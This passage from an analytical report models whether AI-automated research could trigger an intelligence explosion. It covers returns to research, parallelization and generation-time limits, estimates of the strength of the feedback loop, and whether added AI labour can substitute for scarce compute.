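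On the other hand, *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, suggests that AI is quickly getting better at this. The gain from an AI system's choices doubles with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, had assumed that a doubling took about 8 points. With the faster rate, better judgment alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution take less time than the last in 88 percent of the model's simulations, up from 51 percent.

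The two findings are compatible because the first is about how good agents are now and the second is about how quickly they are improving. *TasteVal* is more relevant to Lambert's forecast because he expects the intuition of the best few researchers to remain the final bottleneck. But the 88 percent figure is based on the assumption that the recent rate of improvement continues throughout the forecast.

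### How many researchers can work at once

Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is that agents get in each other's way. A researcher can find work for three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and he doubts many could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas.

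*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies two old rules from computer science to work with AI. Amdahl's law is that the steps that must happen one after another limit how much extra workers can speed up a job. If those steps make up 5 percent of a project, four agents finish it 3.5 times as fast as one, 40 agents 14 times as fast and 400 agents 19 times as fast, but no number of agents can finish it 20 times as fast. Brooks's law is that the effort of communication grows with the square of the team's size, because it depends on the number of pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million.

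But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project. A company with more agents can also take on more or larger projects, a case covered by a third rule, Gustafson's law. For AI research as a whole, the important question is whether the extra projects would produce anything new.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this question into the economic models. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as much, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

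The usual idea production function sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress eight times as fast, and a million times as many make it 63 times as fast. As a counterexample, Trammell describes a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. Better simulators might let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and in his model research is limited by either the supply of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer.

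A simplified version shows how this changes the forecast. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency A. Suppose the number who can usefully work at once rises only as A^q. If q is below one, this limit eventually takes over, and then

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λq − β)

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's central estimates of 0.3 for λ and 1.2 for r, so β is 0.25. It assumes that the limit applies from the start and that the first doubling takes a year.

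| q | What happens to software progress |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | It accelerates, and infinitely many doublings fit into 29 years |
| 0.9 | It accelerates more slowly, and infinitely many doublings fit into 73 years |
| 0.83 | Each doubling takes a year, so growth is exponential |
| 0.7 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell describes. They also show why past growth rates can mislead forecasters. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, because the number of human researchers grew slowly enough for tools and organisations to keep up. Forecasters therefore can't tell from that period's data how many researchers would have been too many. If estimates put r below one, progress on a fixed stock of chips won't explode in his model either. If they put it above one, the outcome still depends on q, which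 almost nobody has studied.

Trammell doubts that AI research could use unlimited researchers, for two reasons. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers would also need a million plans that don't overlap and a way to learn from each other's results.

There are good replies to both. Human researchers interviewed by Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that a much larger AI workforce could design better experiments and run them at smaller scales, which should also make many of them shorter. On coordination, Trammell himself expects AI systems that do research to be much easier to organise than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so the number that can work together might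 jump when AI takes over the research. They also won't leave to found competitors.

The similarity of AI agents to one another is a bigger problem for now. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied than human ones eventually. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to the usual evidence for it and to forecasts of when it will come. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve NanoGPT and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

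### The time each generation takes

Suppose none of these limits applied, and AI systems kept designing better successors with no loss at all. Their capability could still not become infinite on any date unless the time for each round shrank towards zero. Ord proves this by treating self-improvement as a series of separate rounds instead of a continuous flow. If A_n is capability after n rounds and f(A_n) is the improvement that the next round adds, then

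A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

However large f is, each round adds a finite amount to a finite capability, so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. It can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then.

The next step is to put the rounds on a calendar. If round n takes time T_n, which Ord calls the generation time, the first n rounds finish at

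t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any date, and there is no singularity. A singularity is possible only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a month, and so on, add up to one month. Rounds of one month, half a month, a third of a month, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

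Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Capability exceeds every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

The second condition is easy to meet, since adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on is enough. But even enormous gains per round can't make up for failing the first. With separate rounds, a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds get shorter, whereas in the continuous equations from earlier it seemed to depend on how strongly capability feeds back into itself.

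A few invented cases show how much room this leaves below infinity.

| How the rounds go | Rounds in the first year | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a month and doubles capability | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| Each takes a month, and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on | 12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Each doubles capability, and the time falls by 10 percent a round from 30 days to a minimum of 3 | 53 | 9 × 10^15 |
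| The same with no minimum | Infinitely many within 300 days | Infinite |

In the first row, each round takes at least a month, so a 4,096-fold gain is the most a year can bring. That is finite, but it is enormous. The second row is faster than exponential and has no singularity. Ord considers this kind of growth the normal result of a strong feedback loop with a minimum generation time. It can occur in continuous equations too, for example when

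dA/dt = A · log A

makes capability grow double-exponentially, but there it requires a very particular formula. Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this formula for the same reason. In a footnote, Ord quotes him as finding it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

An AI system can redesign the program that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks growth would probably speed up at first, as AI replaced people and shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth might settle into a very fast exponential, and it would level off as capability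 neared some upper limit.

Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which improvements take effect after a delay. If R is 2 and a development cycle lasts six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much research effort a company adds. Shorter cycles would raise that limit.

People who expect an explosion can accept nearly all of this, because hardly anyone predicts infinite capability. Eth and Davidson would still count the second row of the table as an explosion, because progress keeps speeding up. A model with a singularity can also describe growth well for many doublings before the minimum generation time starts to matter. Ord's result weakens forecasts of an exact date much more than it weakens forecasts of very rapid change.

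It also makes a runaway harder to recognise. Suppose capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points. Capability would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, but someone who applied the standard equation to the first three months might expect a singularity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity using measurements from a limited period without strong assumptions about what comes next. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

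Ord also warns against taking comfort from a finite speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the growth curve would keep its present shape, but each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

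## Are the gains from AI research large enough to sustain themselves?

Three estimates from September and October 2026 address whether the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues find it a little over half as strong as it needs to be. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress explodes about half the time. The three estimates rely on much of the same public evidence and differ mainly in their assumptions where that evidence is lacking.

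### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

Cunningham and colleagues start from the condition given earlier, that the direct loop, with a strength of 1 − β, and the core loop through AI capability must add up to more than one. For the core loop, suppose that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by c percent, and that 1 percent more capability raises research effort by e percent. Research effort has the exponent λ in the idea production function, so the condition is

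(1 − β) + λ · e · c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) · e · c > 1

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent gain in efficiency would raise research effort by 1 percent, so e · c would equal one and only r would matter. While people still do much of the work, r, e and c all matter.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples every year. Because staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs also triple every year, which makes r equal to one.

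The value of c comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across AI models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would. They define capability so that a one percent increase corresponds to a hundredth of a point on the index, which makes c about 6.5.

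They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining parameter, e. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

To see how far AI is from this, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, and the three factors multiply to only 0.56. (These percentages are logarithmic growth rates, which are a little lower than ordinary ones when growth is fast.)

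If efficiency triples every year, better algorithms add about seven ECI points a year. At a gain of 9 percent per point, those seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9. But research inputs had to triple every year to keep efficiency growing at that rate. If companies stopped adding people and chips, better AI would replace only part of the lost growth in inputs, and progress would slow.

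### How fast algorithms are improving

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year. Published estimates of this rate vary widely, partly because they cover different parts of AI development. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, looked at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and colleagues covered all of model development, as did Ho in a later estimate. In the table, research inputs still triple every year and c stays at 6.5, so only the growth of efficiency changes.

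| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, the largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho, whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

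With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent from Anthropic's survey is now high enough, and the verdict flips.

However, tenfold growth doesn't fit well with a c of 6.5, because together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, and some of that gain presumably came from larger training runs. In one breakdown that Tadepalli cites, software accounts for about half of the rise in a similar index. On that basis, software added at most about eight points a year to the Claude models. The gain needed per point is then at least 14 percent however fast efficiency grows, because a higher r goes with a lower c. This makes the flip less convincing, although one company's models are limited evidence.

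A different problem is that many improvements work better in larger training runs, according to estimates from Gundlach and colleagues. Tadepalli reports that they traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6 amounts to only 9 percent a year. If companies could no longer increase the size of their training runs, past growth in efficiency might be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve.

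### What a fourfold gain in productivity is worth

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and other measurements are much lower. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

Trials could give more reliable answers, but those run so far have had problems. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real issues from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. AI made them less productive. METR later ran a larger study with 57 developers, but found that the developers had been selective about which tasks they submitted and had reported their time unreliably. We can't learn much from either trial about the AI models of late 2026.

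A second reason to discount the fourfold figure is that researchers are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company spends its money where it is most useful, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending between inputs. Under that assumption, making researchers four times as productive would multiply research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6, if the computing power for experiments stayed the same.

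The next table shows the strength of the whole loop for several possible gains over the 16 points, with r = 1 and c = 6.5.

| Gain over 16 ECI points | Research effort added per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold for researchers, who make up a third of inputs | 3% | 0.19 |
| 4-fold for research as a whole | 9% | 0.56 |
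| 8-fold for research as a whole | 13% | 0.84 |

The last row corresponds to a figure from Anthropic, whose engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research productivity, but even an eightfold gain in productivity would have fallen short of the roughly twelvefold gain needed to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

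Research may not progress faster just because individual researchers work faster. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it's unclear how much users have gained. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He suspects that AI will make this worse, because researchers who use the same models may end up with similar ideas.

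However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes a later guess by METR that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. That guess also suggests that the response may be rising. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak on average since early 2025 than that it is too weak now.

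### Where a shortfall of 5 to 10 times could come from

A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam credits their model in a chart of the loop's strength, so Naam's larger shortfall must come from a different value for at least one of the three factors.

The factor c is unlikely to explain the difference. It would have to be between 1.2 and 2.3 instead of 6.5, and Cunningham and colleagues regard it as the best measured of the three. If r explained the difference, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow only 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year, which is at or below the low end of the estimates in the first table. But research effort would need to rise by only 1.5 to 3 percent per ECI point to produce Naam's range, and such a figure can plausibly be reached in two ways. One is to apply the fourfold gain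 to researchers alone, as in the third row of the second table.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the other approach, which starts from what companies spend. They treat AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by a measure of their quality. Estimates of how companies can trade training compute against inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, imply that a model one ECI point better is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old one. How much extra copies add to research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. If that share is 10 percent, one ECI point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, which matches Naam's range.

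Naam therefore probably disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues mainly about how much improvements in AI add to research, and less about diminishing returns. According to Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, which is consistent with this interpretation.

The spending calculation reaches the 15 percent threshold only if at least half of the research budget goes to running AI models. No company publishes this share, and it may be changing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the research compute it used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth makes research respond more strongly to better AI, but it also means that research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year. If running AI had started at 5 percent of spending and briefly grown at that rate, with efficiency still tripling every year, r would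 fall from 1 to about 0.7 because the same efficiency gains would have taken more research inputs.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, mainly because of diminishing returns. Smith reports that they found AI progress speeding up while each unit of progress cost more. But their objection, like Allen's complexity brake, is that research gets harder, and the models already include this.

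### Two kinds of progress that AI research needs

Cunningham and colleagues combine everything AI adds to research into a single number, e. Tadepalli separates two ways that contribution can grow. AI can learn to do more research tasks, which he calls capability, or it can use the same computing power to produce more on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. He argues that neither can make up for a lack of the other.

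An example shows why. Let L be the amount of human labour and X the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half, research output is

R = 1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

as long as there is enough AI labour to cover the tasks it can do. If there isn't, people help with those tasks too, and R is simply L + X. The table sets L at one.

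| Share of tasks AI can do | R with AI labour at 10 times human labour | R with AI labour at 1,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour barely helps, because research is limited by the half that people still have to do. If human labour is set at 1 and AI labour is fixed at 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent doesn't help either, because total labour is still only 11. Research output rises to several hundred only when both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do increase.

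The two limits lead to two conditions for an explosion. One is the limit from total labour. Suppose that AI labour grows in proportion to A^η, where A is the level of AI technology, so a larger η means that AI becomes cheaper to run more quickly. Once AI labour greatly exceeds human labour, research output can grow no faster than A^η. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A ≤ constant · A^(λη − β)

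Progress can keep accelerating only if λη is greater than β. Tadepalli calls the ratio λη/β the efficiency returns, so this means the efficiency returns must exceed one. The other limit is the ceiling from tasks that only people can do. Because of that ceiling, the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), must also exceed one, as derived earlier.

In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up. Efficiency returns are Eth and Davidson's r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. An r above one is therefore not enough on its own for progress to speed up in this model, because people may still limit the pace of research.

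### Why the simulations come out near even

Researchers can't observe λ, β, η or μ directly, but Tadepalli shows that both returns equal ratios of growth rates they can measure or estimate.

For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one by Gundlach and colleagues. They used prices to infer the fall in computing power needed to run open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated a 3.2-fold improvement a year. The other three estimates, which have equal weight, are for pretraining efficiency, image recognition and the 9 percent a year that doesn't depend on scale. The combined rate is 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold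 a year. These rates give efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

This central estimate is so close to one that reasonable choices can put it above or below one. Leaving out the rate that doesn't depend on scale raises it to 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input alongside staff means inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers the estimate to 0.80. Within the model, slowing efficiency growth by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion at the central estimate.

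For capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the share of tasks left to people is shrinking, and no list of AI research tasks exists from which to count them. He therefore uses METR's time horizon, in four steps:

1. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. About 46 percent of its growth comes from better software, so software alone would double it roughly every 285 days.
2. Longer tasks make up the work that AI can't yet do. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
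3. At that pace, software progress cuts the human share by almost 70 percent a year.
4. With σ at 0.61, a fall of about 28 percent a year would be enough for an explosion.

Comparing the two rates of decline on a logarithmic scale gives the capability returns of 3.45 reported earlier. The interval is wide (0.60 to 8.22) because some of the inputs are very uncertain. For example, the 60 percent figure is based on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30 percent and the returns to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, meaning that extra work on one task could never make up for too little on another, the returns would be about 0.5.

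Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A better supported result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth lead to explosive growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

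Naam's later work, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), challenges estimates of AI capability. It compares METR-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on the research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based task lengths for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap of this kind doesn't change Tadepalli's estimate, since the calculation uses only the growth of the horizon. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend between June and October. If the other inputs are right, capability returns fall below one when the horizon takes longer than about 15 months to double. OpenAI's figures for lower success rates, given earlier, suggest faster growth. In March its agents completed 23 percent of two- to four-hour tasks,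 and in October they completed a larger share of four- to eight-hour tasks. The length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work. Capability seems likely to be growing fast enough to keep returns above one, but reliability may be growing more slowly.

### Why a weak loop today could still lead to an explosion

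Tadepalli's 49 percent and the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues can both be right because they describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI have recently added to research, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading once AI does most of the work.

In the example with σ at one half, suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks and supplies as much labour as the human staff. Making AI 1 percent more efficient then raises research output by only 0.16 percent. Once AI can do 90 percent of tasks and supplies ten times as much labour, the same improvement adds 0.89 percent. The loop can strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, so a measurement below one today doesn't rule out an explosion later.

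The models also differ in which feedback loops they include. Tadepalli's efficiency condition depends on trained models needing less compute to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calibration but add it in an appendix. The loop would have to contribute 0.44 to raise their total from 0.56 to one. They think it is weak at present because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment found few further improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

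Tadepalli's estimate may be too favourable because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The growth rates also come from different periods, with staff growth measured since late 2022 and the fall in running costs between April 2024 and November 2025. But the model may understate what AI could do, because it counts an AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as a more efficient researcher.

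### What companies could publish

A few companies hold most of the missing numbers. Tadepalli's results suggest starting with efficiency, because knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes in his simulations, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. The most useful figure for this purpose would be how much less computing power the leading models need each year to do the same work. Measuring efficiency at several sizes of training run would also show how much of the progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose the computing power used to train their models since 2024, because outside estimates have become unreliable.

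To calculate r, researchers also need to know how quickly research inputs are growing. Companies could report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how each part changes over time. Total staff numbers are a poor substitute because they include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues would like separate figures for researchers and engineers, broken down by seniority. The share spent on running AI would be especially useful because it would also test the most likely explanation for Naam's low estimate.

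The hardest quantity to measure is how much research effort rises with capability. Existing trials usually compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the loop depends on how much more a better model helps than a worse one. A company could test this by randomly giving teams an older or a newer model and comparing how much research they complete. At the threshold, teams with the newer model would complete about 15 percent more if the models were one ECI point apart, which would be easy to miss, and about twice as much if they were five points apart.

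It would also help to know whether extra researchers are useful without extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams receive, but say this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Some companies have begun to release relevant data. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing detailed success rates and criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of the company. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. If it published the individual ratings and updated them regularly, Tadepalli could measure how fast the human share is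 shrinking instead of inferring it from 15 long benchmark tasks.

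## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power and data?

The simplest models of a software explosion assume that AI research needs only researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas and data to train models. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same, so it could continue only if extra thinking could replace extra experiments.

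### How AI companies use their chips

An AI company needs chips to train the models it releases, to run experiments that help it decide how to build them, and increasingly to run AI agents that help with the research. Better software doesn't help all three equally. If models take less computing power to run, the same chips can support more agents, but experiments that involve training need as much computing power as before.

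Companies spend only a minority of their R&D computing budgets on the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, two of which published their spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
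|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. These shares are rough. Excluding one family of video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than calculations, and chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

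A company short of chips for experiments can't free up many by cutting back on final training. If OpenAI had trained no final models in 2024, it would have had only about a tenth more computing power for everything else. Buying more chips is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on training models.

### What happens when only the researchers multiply

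How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace it. The table shows research output as labour grows while computing power stays at one, assuming the two start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
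| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | Unlimited |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that a σ as low as 0.7 would be enough to make a software explosion fizzle out. But 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if AI can do everything a human researcher does and the stock of chips is fixed:

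- If σ is above one, labour can replace computing power well enough that progress explodes whenever r is above one, as in the simpler models.
- If σ is exactly one, progress explodes only if (1 − γ) · r is above one, where γ is computing power's share of research spending.
- If σ is below one, research output has a ceiling, and progress explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

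Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

Even in the middle case, r would have to exceed three if computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They also estimate r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, and they assume algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. That gives an r of about 0.96, which the shortage of chips would cut to about 0.3.

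### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies responded to changing prices. If a company keeps its costs down, it will use more computing power per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to salaries, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is computing power for research, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. If that price halves relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2.58 uses six times as much computing power per researcher, while a company with a σ of zero uses the same amount per researcher as before.

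The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives 27 observations. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, and chip prices from Epoch AI's data on rental rates. Whitfill and Wu took some of the wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.

This baseline estimate puts σ at 2.58, so labour replaces computing power easily. But it assumes that a researcher with a given amount of computing power is equally well equipped whether the company's latest model is small or huge. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to full size, what matters is how many such tests they can run. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the "frontier experiments" specification, the number of useful experiments is

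E = x · (computing power for research) / (computing power for training)

where x is higher if researchers can learn from tests much smaller than the final training run. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

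An invented example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages while training runs become ten times as large, and a company responds by giving each researcher ten times as much computing power. If σ is calculated from the amount of computing power used, it is 3.3, a very strong response to the lower price. But each full-size experiment now costs five times as much relative to a researcher's wage, and the company still runs as many per researcher as before. Calculated from the number of experiments, σ is zero because the company hasn't replaced any of them with labour.

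The choice also determines whether better software can relieve the shortage. Eth and Davidson answered this objection by arguing that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. That works for experiments that aim at a fixed level of performance. But if companies use every efficiency gain to train a better model, and experiments have to keep up with that model, the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

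Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the baseline estimate is. Calculating chip prices differently lowers the baseline σ below one, where an explosion becomes implausible. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to rule out a value below one.

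Another reason to doubt the baseline is that, if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet it changes it completely. The frontier estimate also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they set it at a third of the computing power for training at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. (By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training that year.) Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect σ, but a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect of changing that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

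AI researchers might also find ways to need fewer large experiments. The human researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to limit progress, but thought that abundant AI labour could catch subtle bugs, stop bad runs early and concentrate on improvements that need little testing, such as the software around a model. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. However, if σ is below one, getting ten times as much from every experiment raises the ceiling on research output tenfold, but only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding such savings, which in the formula means that x keeps rising.

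### Algorithms that work best in large training runs

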